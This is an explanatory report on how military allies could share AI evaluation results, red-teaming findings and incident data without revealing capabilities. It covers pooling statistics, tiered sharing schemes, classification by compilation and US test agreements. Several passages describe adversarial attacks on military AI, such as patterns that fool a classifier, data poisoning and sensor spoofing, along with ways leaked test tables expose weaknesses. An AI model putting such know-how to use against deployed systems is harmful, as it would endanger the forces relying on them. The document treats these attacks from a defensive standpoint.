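# Sharing AI Evaluation Results and Incident Data Among Military Allies Without Leaking Capabilities

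## What allies would share and why it is sensitive

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, plan supply, defend networks, steer uncrewed vehicles and propose targets. They test these systems before fielding them, attack them to find weak points, and record what goes wrong in service. Allies have good reason to compare these records because they fight together and increasingly depend on one another's software. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II Advanced Capabilities webinar transcript* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States ran AI algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft to help process data from the partners' sonobuoys, the floating listening devices that detect submarines. The crew of such an aircraft would want to know how often the software misses a submarine, and a partner may already have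 measured it.

An enemy would want to know the same thing. Anyone who reads a system's results can infer much about what it can do and where it fails. Capability leakage is what a reader can infer from shared data about a system's strengths, limits or weaknesses beyond what its owner meant to disclose.

### The material

Test and evaluation is the military term for measuring a system and judging whether it is fit for use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, which generates data under stated conditions, from evaluation, which applies judgement to the data. It distinguishes both from the decision to field the system, which usually rests with an authority outside the test organisation and also depends on cost, schedule and operational need. Two allies with the same test data can therefore reasonably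 reach different decisions.

An evaluation result is a measurement of how an AI system performs or behaves under stated conditions. For example, a navy might report that the image classifier on its patrol drone identified 282 of 300 small boats in daylight and calm seas (this example and those below are invented). The number means little without the configuration the navy tested: the exact model version, settings, sensors, software and operators.

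A red-teaming finding is a weakness that testers discover by deliberately attacking or misleading a system. The navy's testers might learn that a boat under a sheet with a certain pattern of stripes registers as foam. Such a finding shows that a determined person can cause the failure, but it does not include a failure rate. A red team that finds nothing may not have tried hard enough. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore treats results about deliberate misuse as applying only to the effort and system version tested.

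Incident reports come from AI systems in use. An incident is an event in which an AI system's failure or misuse caused or contributed to harm. For example, air-defence software labels a friendly drone as hostile, the crew fires, and falling wreckage injures two sailors. If the officer on watch notices the wrong label and cancels the launch, the event is a near miss, which could have become an incident but caused no harm. Investigators value near misses because they involve the same faults as incidents and all the witnesses survive to describe what happened.

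### The groups and their rules

NATO, with 32 member states, is the largest group in which such sharing could happen. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. AUKUS joins Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its Pillar II covers advanced technology. By 2023, the three governments were describing how they shared AI and its underlying data, in an account published by the US Department of War. Countries also make bilateral agreements. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) counted eleven countries that had such agreements with the United States on test and evaluation.

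Every additional recipient raises the risk that an item will leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each receiving government has an independent 1% chance per year of losing a given item. The yearly risk is then about 2% if one AUKUS member shares with the other two, 4% if a Five Eyes member shares with the other four, and 27% if a NATO member shares with the other 31.

Governments control this risk with rules that long predate AI. Classification sorts information by the damage disclosure would do, and restricts each level to people with the required clearance and a need to know. Releasability markings show which countries may see an item. Under originator control, whoever supplied the information decides who else may receive it, so Canada could not give a British test report to Norway without Britain's permission. Partners outside an alliance may also need a formal arrangement. NATO concluded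 one with Moldova on 19 November to help protect the exchange of classified information (NATO, 2026).

These rules slow the sharing of every kind of data. *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging* (Vergun, 2024) reports that Bill Streilein, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's AI office, called classification a barrier to sharing with foreign partners and thought policy was a bigger difficulty than technology. A senior NATO intelligence official acknowledged that members still share commercial data with one another through exceptions and workarounds (Defense News, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, 2026).

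### What pooling gains

One reason to share test results is that more trials put a tighter bound on a system's failure rate. If one ally runs 300 independent trials and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the failure rate is p. Statisticians conventionally set that chance to 5% and solve for p, which gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). By the same formula, as *R-BED* reports, 29 clean trials put the rate below 10% and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. Medical researchers approximate the bound by dividing three by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples above 30.

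If five allies each run 300 comparable trials, also without a failure, the pool holds 1,500 trials and the bound drops to about 0.2%, or one failure in 500 uses. A single ally would have to do five times the testing to reach that bound alone. The larger sample matters most for rare faults. A system that fails once in 200 uses has about a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure, so a single ally could easily miss the problem. Its chance of passing 1,500 trials without a failure is about one in 1,800.

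Pooling also lets allies test for rarer faults. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that the number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. If a tester can run only so many trials, even a perfect score is too little evidence to matter for failure rates below some threshold. Five equal partners can run five times as many trials together, which lowers that threshold to a fifth. The gain is still limited, because showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses would take roughly 300,000 trials without a failure, and few alliances will run that many on a physical weapon.

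The 0.2% figure holds only if all five allies tested the same configuration under the same conditions. If each runs its own version of the model, or one tests in a Baltic winter and another in the Gulf, they have five separate bounds of about 1%. The trials must also be independent. If five allies feed the same 300 recorded images to the same software, they will normally get the same 300 answers, and pooling them adds nothing to one ally's test. A clean record is also weak evidence if the tester was not looking carefully, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were before trusting a count of zero.

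Results from tests run under different conditions are also useful. Stanley-Lockman argued that a wider range of test environments can make AI systems more reliable, and that when a system behaves predictably in an unfamiliar environment, allies have evidence that it is suited to more than its owner's own test process. Allies learn something about more conditions from such results, but the results do not tighten the bound for any one condition.

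AI agents make it much harder to ensure that allies are testing the same system. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and may keep a memory between sessions. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that agents weaken. One is that the system stays stable. An agent that retains memory changes from week to week even when nobody has declared a change, so two allies who bought identical agents in January may be testing different systems by March. Militaries are already buying agents. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues think that narrow claims about such systems, such as those confined to a bounded mission, remain supportable, provided that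 the methods behind them mature. If so, allies could pool evidence for those claims but little else.

This arithmetic does not apply to red-teaming findings or incident reports. If one ally discovers the striped sheet and shares the finding, the others do not have to search for it. A well-documented report of one accident gives every user of the system reason to look for a fault that 1,500 clean trials could have missed.

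### What the same data costs

Suppose the five allies each test the same boat-detecting camera in different weather instead of all repeating one test. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Trials | Boats missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Dusk | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Rain | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Fog | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| Low sun behind the boat | 300 | 84 | 28% |
| All conditions | 1,500 | 135 | 9% |

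An attacker who knew only the overall miss rate and arrived at random, in weather as mixed as in the tests, would get past the camera about one time in eleven. An attacker with the full table can wait until the sun is low, approach from its direction, and get through more than one time in four. The defenders need the low-sun result just as much, because it shows them when to switch on a radar or double the watch. An ally that receives only the 9% figure has less to leak, but it will trust the camera too much at sunrise.

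This basic conflict between learning and secrecy is sharper for the other kinds of material. The finding about the striped sheet is close to a set of instructions. An incident report may reveal where a system is deployed and how its crew uses it, as well as the fault itself.

Camouflage is only one of the threats. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes adversaries who steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), poison its training data, blind or spoof its sensors, disable its data relays or damage its hardware. Detailed test results would help them choose among these attacks. Kunertova advises NATO to keep its sensitive AI assets a black box to adversaries without letting the ambiguity erode internal accountability. This is difficult in an alliance, where accountability depends on people outside the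 force that owns a system being able to see how it fails.

Her study also gives a reason for openness among allies. As AI-enabled systems grow more complex, she writes, foreign interference becomes difficult to distinguish from ordinary system failure. Several allies that compare the dates, places and symptoms of strange malfunctions are more likely to recognise an attack than one ally guessing from a single case.

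### The public position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known standing exchange through which allies pool military AI incident data or test results. Some NATO plans and forums come close. In its 2024 AI strategy, NATO aims for the key elements of an Alliance-wide testing and evaluation landscape, built on test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence technology. Slides from NATO (2024) describe its Data and AI Review Board as a forum where allies share best practices, which falls short of sharing results on named systems. In 2026, NCIA, the alliance's communications and information agency, introduced a framework for drawing structured insights about interoperability from events and exercises. A NATO exploratory team on securing AI has links to ATLAS, a collection of adversary tactics against AI systems that MITRE, an American non-profit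 research organisation, maintains with a community of more than 80 organisations. All of this depends on goodwill because, as CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* points out, the alliance has no means of enforcing AI standards.

Joint trials, by contrast, do take place. Portugal hosted the REPMUS exercise from 31 August to 25 September 2026, which brought together representatives of 36 navies and 300 uncrewed systems (NATO, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in another exercise in November. If more allies rely on the same commercial models, their configurations will become more similar and pooled results will be more informative, although each force will still add its own tools, data and settings.

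Civilian reporting systems do not fill the gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents contain only what the press has covered or someone has voluntarily reported. Armed forces have little reason to volunteer such reports. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its proposed criteria on ten cases but excludes the one on military targeting, Israel's reported use of the Lavender and Gospel systems, because military applications are outside its scope. A white paper by American, Indian, European and Chinese specialists, summarized in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), recommended that governments share lessons from military AI and consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents".

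Politics has since made agreement harder. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) describes the United States as increasingly putting speed first and rejecting regulatory constraints, while Europeans care more about safe and accountable integration. Adoption of military AI is also uneven across Europe, according to the report, and allies that have fielded little have few results to offer in return.

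A classified exchange could exist despite the lack of public evidence. David Nockels, who leads Australia's part of AUKUS Pillar II, said in mid-2026 that much of its work is classified. The work he could discuss included the patrol-aircraft trial, AI models that the three countries had developed together and put on robotic systems, and a late-2025 exercise in which the partners tested about 30 industry products and worked with the makers on vulnerabilities as they appeared. He mentioned no shared pool of AI test results or incident reports. The partners must have exchanged some findings during the exercise to work on vulnerabilities together, but it is not public whether anyone keeps those findings in a form that the other two countries can consult later.

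## Judging what each result would give away

Before an armed force chooses a channel for a test report, someone has to judge what a reader could learn from each item in it. A formula for computing error rates gives nothing away, but a folder of images that fooled the software could help an enemy fool it again. There appears to be no public rulebook for making these judgments about military AI. The closest guides come from civilian AI testing and the older practice of classifying weapons data.

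### Two questions and three tiers

Several governments run AI safety institutes, civilian bodies that test advanced AI models. In 2024 they formed an international network, known since December 2025 as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The leading AI companies are based in the UK and US, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) asks what those two countries' institutes should share with the other members.

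Her procedure applies to any item that would do some good if shared, for instance by building trust or helping members agree about risks. Officials ask whether the item contains proprietary or otherwise sensitive information, and whether a leak could advance research into AI capabilities or increase national security risks. Each answer can be no, unclear or yes. If both answers are no, the institute shares the item by default. If either is yes, the institute withholds the item from the Network for now, but might still share it bilaterally with a trusted ally. If at least one answer is unclear and neither is yes, officials decide according to domestic priorities.

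| Tier | What Thurnherr places in it |
|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons about running an institute; evaluation standards; risk management standards; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | Early research results; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; evaluation results for models already released |
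| "High trust": keep from the Network for now | Evaluation results for unreleased models; access to those models; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; model weights and other trade secrets |

The usual categories of results, methods and incidents each span more than one tier. Allies can freely share an agreed definition of an incident, but a detailed report of a break-in at an AI company could show other thieves where to look. Evaluation standards are safe to share, but a full account of how testers drew a dangerous ability out of a model could help someone else do the same. Timing also matters, because an evaluation result moves down a tier on the day the company releases the model.

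Thurnherr presents the scheme as provisional and expects its categories to need splitting, since results on one topic may be much more sensitive than results on another. She also mentions that sharing may create a research monoculture if institutes all adopt the same methods. Allies that copied one another's test plans would run the same risk, because if one forgot to test a condition, the others would miss it too.

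### What changes for a weapon

The question about proprietary information applies to military systems in much the same way. Thurnherr worries that AI companies will tell their governments less if their secrets are shared too widely, and a defence supplier has the same reason to withhold information.

The question about harm is much less useful for sorting results, because almost any result about a weapon would help an enemy a little. *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), which sets out the Pentagon's rules for deciding what to classify, lists accuracy, limitations, reaction time and failure rates among the items that may need protection. An official who applied Thurnherr's scheme to a weapon would answer yes on nearly every page, so the whole report would be placed in the top tier.

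The American rules avoid this by grading the harm. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Officials consider whether a stated level of performance would help a hostile intelligence service or prompt another country to develop countermeasures. They also consider how long the United States can expect to keep its lead, and whether surprise is part of the weapon's value. Some performance figures may be worth publishing to demonstrate military strength.

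Under the same rules, officials must leave an item unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and they may not classify anything to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. They therefore cannot classify a test score merely because it is poor. Officials decide separately whether an ally may see the score, and they record that decision in the item's releasability marking.

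The top tier also serves a different purpose in an alliance. Thurnherr withholds "high trust" items from a broad civilian network but allows bilateral sharing with trusted allies. Such sharing is normal among military allies, so they have to decide how much detail a particular ally needs. A scheme that ends at "do not share for now" gives little help with that decision.

Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that anyone can test a publicly available model, so sharing the results generally gives away little unless they expose a catastrophic vulnerability. Results for unreleased and military models can reveal more. In his example, a state might well withhold the finding that a model can detect the movements of a mobile nuclear launcher. When an army fields a weapon, its enemies have a reason to want the test results but usually can't run the tests themselves. This suggests that a force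 building on a commercial model can share results for the model as sold fairly safely, but needs to take much more care with results obtained after training it on reconnaissance images.

### How much to tell each audience

In July 2026 Canada's AI safety institute, part of the innovation ministry (ISED), published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide for anyone who evaluates AI models. It advises evaluators to share information by default and, at a minimum, to state what the test was for and which uses it covers, how they measured performance, which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have any conflict of interest.

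ISED illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its performance on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87 may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. An ally choosing between two systems needs the intervals as much as the scores.

The advice also covers what to hold back:

- datasets with dangerous contents, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons
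- findings from adversarial testing that would help someone misuse the model
- test questions that developers could use as training data, which would make later scores meaningless

Evaluators who withhold a dataset can still describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps supply invented examples. How much detail they should share depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more under suitable controls, and the developer may need everything, including the vulnerabilities it has to fix.

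This division by audience suits an alliance, although allies do not all belong to the same group. An ally that only fights alongside the system resembles a trusted body. One that operates the system or maintains its software is closer to a developer and may need the images on which the system failed. The minimum report is harder to apply to military systems. ISED wants evaluators to name the model version and settings, but configuration is on the Pentagon's list of details that may need protection, so even the minimum report on a weapon may have to be sent through a classified channel.

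### A worked example: vehicles in smoke

Results broken down by condition are already public for at least one real system, Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to find objects in imagery. According to a report on Nordot that cites Bloomberg, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Like the boat camera's low-sun result, the snow figure is useful to both allies and enemies. The figures date from 2024, so they may reveal little about the current software.

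Suppose that a fictional army tests software that recognises armoured vehicles in drone video. Each of the 1,000 trials shows the software one vehicle.

| Condition | Trials | Recognised | Success rate | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 300 | 294 | 98% | 90% or more |
| Overcast | 200 | 192 | 96% | 90% or more |
| Dusk | 200 | 187 | 93.5% | 90% or more |
| Rain | 200 | 186 | 93% | 90% or more |
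| Smoke | 100 | 61 | 61% | 50% to 74% |
| All conditions | 1,000 | 920 | 92% | 90% or more |

The software recognised 859 of 900 vehicles, or about 95%, across the four ordinary conditions, with a 95% interval of about 94% to 97%. The interval for smoke is far lower, at about 51% to 70%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The army wants to hide the weakness, so it deletes the smoke row and sends the rest, including the total. The recipient subtracts the remaining rows (859 out of 900) from the total (920 out of 1,000) and recovers the smoke result, 61 out of 100.

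Deleting the trial numbers as well still leaves an overall rate of 92%, which is lower than every rate left in the table, so the reader knows that the software did worse in some missing condition. Rounding does not help much either. A reader who knows the trial numbers and sees only "92% overall" and "95% in ordinary conditions" can still work out that the smoke score is between 56 and 73 out of 100. Even the confidence intervals that ISED recommends can reveal the trial numbers, because an interval narrows as the number of trials grows. An interval of 90.2% to 93.5% around a rate of 92% implies about 1,000 trials.

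The army could withhold a second row, as statistical offices do when they publish tables with confidential cells. If it withholds both dusk and smoke, a reader can work out only that the software recognised 248 of 300 vehicles in the two conditions together. The smoke score could be anything from 48 to 100 out of 100. An enemy would probably guess that smoke was the problem anyway, and the ally would lose the dusk result, which was fairly harmless to share. A cleaner solution is to report a total for the four ordinary conditions and say that it does not cover smoke.

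Readers can also work out a withheld result by subtracting one report from another. If the army reports 859 successes in 900 trials in May, then spends a week at a smoke range and reports a total of 920 in 1,000 in June, the difference of 61 successes in 100 trials is the smoke result. Two allies that received different extracts could find it by comparing them. Whoever approves a release therefore needs a record of what has already been released, and to whom.

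The army could send an ally the full table, a table showing only each condition and its band, or a statement that the software met a requirement of 90% over the whole test.

| Version | What an ally learns | What an enemy learns from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | How far to trust the software in each condition, and how firm each figure is | Smoke hides about four vehicles in ten, and ordinary weather hides very few |
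| Banded table | Not to rely on the software alone in smoke | Smoke helps, and roughly how much |
| Pass-or-fail statement | The average was at least 90% | The average was at least 90% |

In this example, the banded table serves the ally almost as well as the full one. With only 100 smoke trials, the army can narrow the true rate only to a range about 20 points wide, so a 25-point band loses little information. For the same reason, the band protects little. An attacker needs to know that smoke works, and the exact percentage hardly changes the plan. The bands do hide small differences and slow progress. If an update raised the smoke score from 61% to 68%, the band would stay the same, and neither a spy nor an ally could see the improvement.

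The pass-or-fail statement gives away the least but, like the boat camera's overall miss rate, it can lead an ally to trust the software too much. Software that recognised every vehicle in ordinary conditions and none in smoke would score 900 out of 1,000 and pass. A separate verdict for each condition would reveal the failure in smoke, but that amounts to a banded table with two bands. Cryptographic proofs could one day let an ally check that a verdict is true without seeing the data, but the verdict would be no more informative.

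An ally could also combine verdicts to work out the score. If the army agreed to say whether the smoke score had reached any threshold the ally named, the ally could halve the remaining range with each question and find the exact score out of 100 in at most seven questions.

The harm from a leak also depends on what the enemy would have guessed without it. Most people would expect smoke to hinder a camera, so leaking the smoke row would mainly confirm that the army has not solved the problem and show how large it is. A weakness that nobody would expect, such as the striped sheet that makes a boat look like foam, deserves much tighter control even if its failure rate is lower.

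### Harmless items that add up

Some inferences need no test scores. Suppose the same army advertises for thermal cameras, books a range with smoke generators, and promises "better performance in poor visibility" in a published software note. Each item is routine, but together they suggest that the software struggles in smoke.

American officials classify a set of unclassified items if the items together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. They call this classification by compilation. A collection's size alone is not normally enough reason to classify it. The Department of Defense also wants officials to consider links with public information and whether AI could expose a capability by combining data.

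Language models have made this kind of reading easy. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) tested how much outsiders could infer about 16 invented companies from their public records. Six automated readers, four of them language models, tried to answer 128 questions about the companies' private affairs. For 56 of the questions, no reader gave a correct answer, and always guessing the most common answer would have matched most of each reader's score. A correct guess about an army's weakness is therefore poor evidence that the army's documents leaked it. The useful test is whether readers guess more accurately with the documents than without them.

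Al Ameen also planted facts in the records and then tried to hide them. Replacing a fact with a true but vaguer statement hid it from all four language models whenever it appeared in only one place, and required 40% less editing than deletion. This gives some support for banded tables, but the test used invented companies that Al Ameen had also used while building the system, and the result covers only facts with a single source. The smoke weakness also shows in the advertisement, the range booking and the software note, so banding the table deals with only one of four sources. Al Ameen allows deletion only when there is a stated reason to think that readers will not treat the gap as a clue. It would be hard to give such a reason for a table of weather conditions that leaves out smoke.

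A model's scores on some tests can also predict its scores on others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 AI models on 133 standard tests, or benchmarks. Two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted its other public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. For newly released models, using only data from before each release, the median error was 4.83 points.

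If an allied system runs on a commercial language model, withholding a few of its scores on general benchmarks may therefore protect very little. It should be much harder to predict the scores of a purpose-built vehicle recogniser, because the method's predictions depend on scores from similar models and related tests, which outsiders rarely have for military systems. A small average error across many benchmarks can also hide a large miss on the one an attacker cares about. But each leaked batch of military results would give an enemy more data for predicting the next.

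ISED advises evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from adversarial findings before sharing them. An army could do this for every release. It could give a language model on a secure network everything a given ally has already received, have it estimate the smoke score, then add the new document and repeat the estimate. If the second estimate is much closer to the true figure, the new document leaks information about the score, whatever its classification. The check has to run on the army's own machines, since sending the collection to an outside service would itself be a leak.

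### Are methods safer to share than results?

A common proposal is for countries to share their testing methods but not their results. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley research group organised, argues for this approach. States could exchange baseline tests and good practice for checking AI systems without describing the systems themselves. They could also publish their minimum performance standards. Naming the officials who approve sensitive capabilities would reveal even less. The report raises the possibility that adversaries could develop some of these tests together, since even rivals want to avoid accidents.

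This works for methods that would suit any system. An ally that learns how the fictional army calculates its confidence intervals, or that it requires at least 100 trials in every condition, can produce comparable results without learning anything about the vehicle recogniser. Thurnherr likewise lists evaluation standards and testing software among the items to share by default.

Methods designed for a particular system are less safe to share. Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods in the "gray area" because techniques that draw out a dangerous ability also work for people who want to use it. The Pentagon's list of sensitive test data includes plans, objectives, equipment and schedules as well as results. A test plan shows what its owner worries about, and what it leaves out can be just as useful to an enemy. The fictional army's plan covers five conditions but not snow, so a reader can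 infer that the army may not know how its software performs in snow.

For adversarial tests, sharing the method is usually more dangerous than sharing the result. A report that the software withstood 180 of 200 attempts to fool it gives an attacker some encouragement but doesn't reveal which attempts worked, while a list of the attempts would include the 20 that did. Sharing test images carries another risk, because a supplier that obtained them could train its software on them and raise its score without making the software better in the field.

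The law can also limit what allies share. Shoker and colleagues note that American arms-export rules restrict what people may tell foreigners about listed technologies, and that many AI companies avoid these restrictions by testing only with information the rules do not cover. Armed forces can seldom do this when they test weapons.

A rule that all methods are safe to share would therefore release some of the material most useful to an attacker. The fictional army could give every ally its statistical procedures and its 90% requirement. But the smoke types it used, its camera positions and the images on which the software failed need the same scrutiny as the score of 61, and the images probably need more.

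## Agreements under which allied militaries exchange test data

Officials who decide that an ally may see a test result still need legal authority to send it. Allies already have many agreements that cover test data. They wrote these agreements for equipment such as aircraft, torpedoes and protective suits, but much of the wording is general enough to cover AI inside military equipment. The United States has the best documented set of these agreements.

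### The International Test and Evaluation Program

Under the International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP), the United States and its partners use one another's test sites, lend each other instruments, jointly test equipment and exchange information. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs the programme. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in combat.

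The legal basis for ITEP is section 2350l of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, enacted in 2001. It allows the Secretary of Defense, with the Secretary of State's agreement, to sign a memorandum with a foreign country or international organisation so that each side can test defence equipment at the other's sites. The visitor pays direct costs such as labour and materials, and contributes to the host's overheads only if the agreement provides for it. The 2011 text of the section, *Cooperative agreements for reciprocal use of test facilities*, covers sites and costs but not data exchange, so the authority to exchange data has to come from the memorandums and the documents signed under them.

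A memorandum sets general conditions for all testing between the partners and can last for decades, as with Japan's, which runs from 2024 to 2049. A project agreement covers one piece of work. It specifies the system and the site, divides responsibilities and sets the security terms. DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)* lists one for fiscal year 2024 that allowed Canada to test a torpedo and the combat systems of its submarine HMCS Windsor at a range in the Bahamas. Partners can add later tests in an annex instead of negotiating a new agreement.

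DOT&E distinguishes four kinds of project document for different needs. The counts below come from the list in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the latest available.

| Project document | When to choose it | Number listed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal use of test facilities | One country wants to test at another's site | 24 | Germany tests rifles in desert, cold and tropical conditions at American ranges |
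| Working group | Partners want to compare methods or data without running a test | 4 | Five countries work on the cybersecurity of joint weapons |
| Cooperative test and evaluation | Partners want to run a test together and share the work | 3 | Australia, the UK and the US test the F-35 fighter |
| Equipment and material transfer | A partner needs instruments, software or samples | 3 | The US Army tests British artillery fuzes with American ammunition |

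For AI, a working group is probably the easiest place to start, because its founding document, the terms of reference, can itself authorise the exchange of information. DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)* for fiscal year 2023 explains this for the cybersecurity group. Allies that want to pool results on a system they all use would do better with a cooperative test agreement, because they can settle the test conditions and data ownership before testing. Reciprocal use is a weaker basis for sharing because the visitor can test its own system and keep the results to itself, although the host's staff may learn a good deal by running the range.

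The United States can also test a foreign product without an agreement between governments. Under Foreign Comparative Testing, the Pentagon contracts directly with the foreign company (Department of Defense briefing, 2025). The program is useful before a purchase, but the results go to the American buyer, so it does little to help allies learn from each other.

### What the numbers show

In fiscal year 2024, the United States held 12 bilateral and two multilateral memorandums. DOT&E counted 16 new project agreements and 17 continuing ones, for a total of 33. A year later the number of memorandums was the same, and DOT&E reported 17 new agreements and 34 in effect. (The 2025 report gives the number of earlier agreements as 19 in one place and 17 in another.)

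These totals overstate the programme's growth. Only four of the agreements on the 2025 list began that year. The other 13 "new" documents were annexes and amendments to agreements, most of them for further tests. Many agreements are also short. Sixteen of the 34 had expired or were due to expire by early December 2026, unless the partners extended them, as they often do.

None of the 34 entries names AI. Three concern autonomous or uncrewed vehicles:

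- The US Army lends Germany instruments and software for testing robotic vehicles, so that the Germans can standardise how they run tests and analyse the data. The loan was due to end in October 2026.
- A German-American working group, which runs until 2028, exchanges data reports and tries to align the two countries' requirements for test instruments.
- An Italian-American working group, which runs until 2030, exchanges test procedures for uncrewed vehicles, including armed ones.

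These projects mostly help the partners run comparable tests, but the public descriptions don't mention any exchange of failure rates for a named AI system.

The F-35 agreement provides for test reports and for help with investigating accidents. A British-American working group on live-fire testing exchanged data on incidents involving combat vehicles in operational theatres, which the two countries used to make their tests more realistic. The group expired in October 2025, and DOT&E lists no successor. Allies could presumably write a similar agreement to exchange incident data on uncrewed vehicles.

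### Slow agreements and a smaller test office

Negotiating an agreement can take longer than an AI model stays current. *International Agreements* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 303 arrangements that the American military departments made with foreign partners between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. The 303 included some agreements on test sites but no working groups or information-exchange annexes. The yearly number fell from 73 in 2022 to 58 in 2025. The Pentagon's central offices typically took 3 to 15 months to review an arrangement, against a general goal of 90 days, and a pause that began in January 2025 lasted at least six months.

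Amending an existing arrangement can also be slow. GAO found that the Pentagon had raised its required notice for substantial amendments from 60 days to six months without telling all the military departments at the time. If a project agreement names one exact version of a model, the partners may need an amendment whenever the supplier updates it. They would do better to name the system and the purpose of the testing in the agreement, and record the full configuration in each test plan and report.

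The American test office has also shrunk. In May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require and to keep only 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. The office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

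GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff took on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. It also reports that a halt to a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the data repository the office relied on. If one contractor holds the allies' shared data, a dispute over that contract can cut them all off.

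ITEP continued despite the cuts and was still adding projects and annexes in fiscal year 2025. But the law allows the programme and does not require it, and DOT&E runs it only because a defence secretary delegated the task in 2003. A later secretary could probably move it or let it lapse. Allies should also ask who produced any American evaluation they receive, since a report from an overstretched official working outside their own field deserves less trust.

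Outsiders may soon find it harder to see what the programme does. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, although the watchdog group POGO found many of the files still online on 17 August. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. This is the reasoning behind classification by compilation, and it has some merit. POGO replies that the removal appears to break laws that require an unclassified annual report to be produced and published online. Critics also warn that the cuts to the office could lead to costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

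The public can also find ITEP's project list in the annual reports. The Pentagon generally does not have to report reciprocal-use agreements or terms of reference outside the department if they are not legally binding. AUKUS is an exception because, according to GAO, Congress requires the Pentagon to report all its non-binding AUKUS instruments.

### The wider groups

The United States has two multinational test memorandums. One is with the other Five Eyes countries. The second, usually called the transatlantic memorandum, is with France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom.

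The Five Eyes countries do nearly all the multinational work in the transatlantic group. All four multinational projects on the 2025 list involve only Five Eyes members. Germany and Italy work with the United States one to one, and France does not appear in any project. This makes the group a less natural basis for a NATO exchange than it appears, although in fiscal year 2022 DOT&E said the partners were considering adding other NATO members.

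The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), which dates from the late 1950s, brings together defence scientists from the same five countries. It mainly supports research, so it suits allies who want to compare algorithms, datasets and early experiments. Its work on autonomy led to trials at Jervis Bay in Australia in 2018, where researchers used shared software to control uncrewed vehicles from several countries. TTCP is less suitable for deciding whether a weapon is ready for service, because its scientists usually do not run the operational tests or own the fielded system.

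AUKUS has gone further with AI. In April 2023, at Upavon in southern England, the three partners operated drones and ground vehicles as a group to detect and track military targets. They exchanged AI models and retrained models while the drones were in flight. Later that year, in Australia, they tested how well robotic vehicles worked under electronic attack. The more recent trials with patrol aircraft and industry products continued this work.

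Exchanging a model gives a partner far more than a table of results would. The partner can run its own tests, including ones the owner did not think of, and may also be able to copy the model or look for ways to defeat it. AUKUS therefore shows that close allies will sometimes accept a large risk of leaking capabilities for a joint trial, but not whether they would keep sending each other results afterwards. The governments' public accounts of the 2023 trials describe what the systems did but give no error rates.

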